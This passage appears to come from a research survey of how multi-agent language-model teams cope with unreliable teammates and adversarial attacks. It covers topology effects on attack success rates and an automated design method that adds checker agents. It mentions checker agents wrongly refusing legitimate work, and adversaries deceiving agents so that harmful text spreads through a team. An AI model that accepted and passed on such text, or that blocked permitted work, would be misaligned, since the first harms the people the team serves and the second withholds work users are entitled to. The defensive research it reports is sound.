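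Even honest teammates fail in ways that random answers don't represent. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose teammates answer the wrong question, leave out necessary details or don't reply at all. Among the 13 models tested, some performed about equally well with reliable teammates but differed from one another with unreliable ones. An agent with unreliable teammates has to notice what is missing and ask again, and voting can't replace that.

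The best topology also depends on whether a team faces failures or attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that more links made teams more resilient, and in one example their designer gave every agent the same number of links instead of routing messages through a central agent. Pan and colleagues' undefended Qwen teams, however, were most vulnerable when fully connected. Their GPT-4o-mini team was least vulnerable when fully connected, with an average attack success rate of 0.3%, compared with 2.8% in a chain and 4.4% in a tree. One explanation is that extra links help agents correct each other if they usually reject harmful text, but help the text spread if they usually accept it.

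*MaMa* (2026) applies automatic design to teams that face an adversary. A language model proposes teams in a game against an attacker, and its best designs often add agents whose only job is to check the others. Many of these designs require at least three agents for any action: one to order it, one to draft it and one to approve it. An adversary that deceives one of these agents still has to get past the others. But any one of them can also block legitimate work, so a team built this way also needs testing for wrongful refusals.
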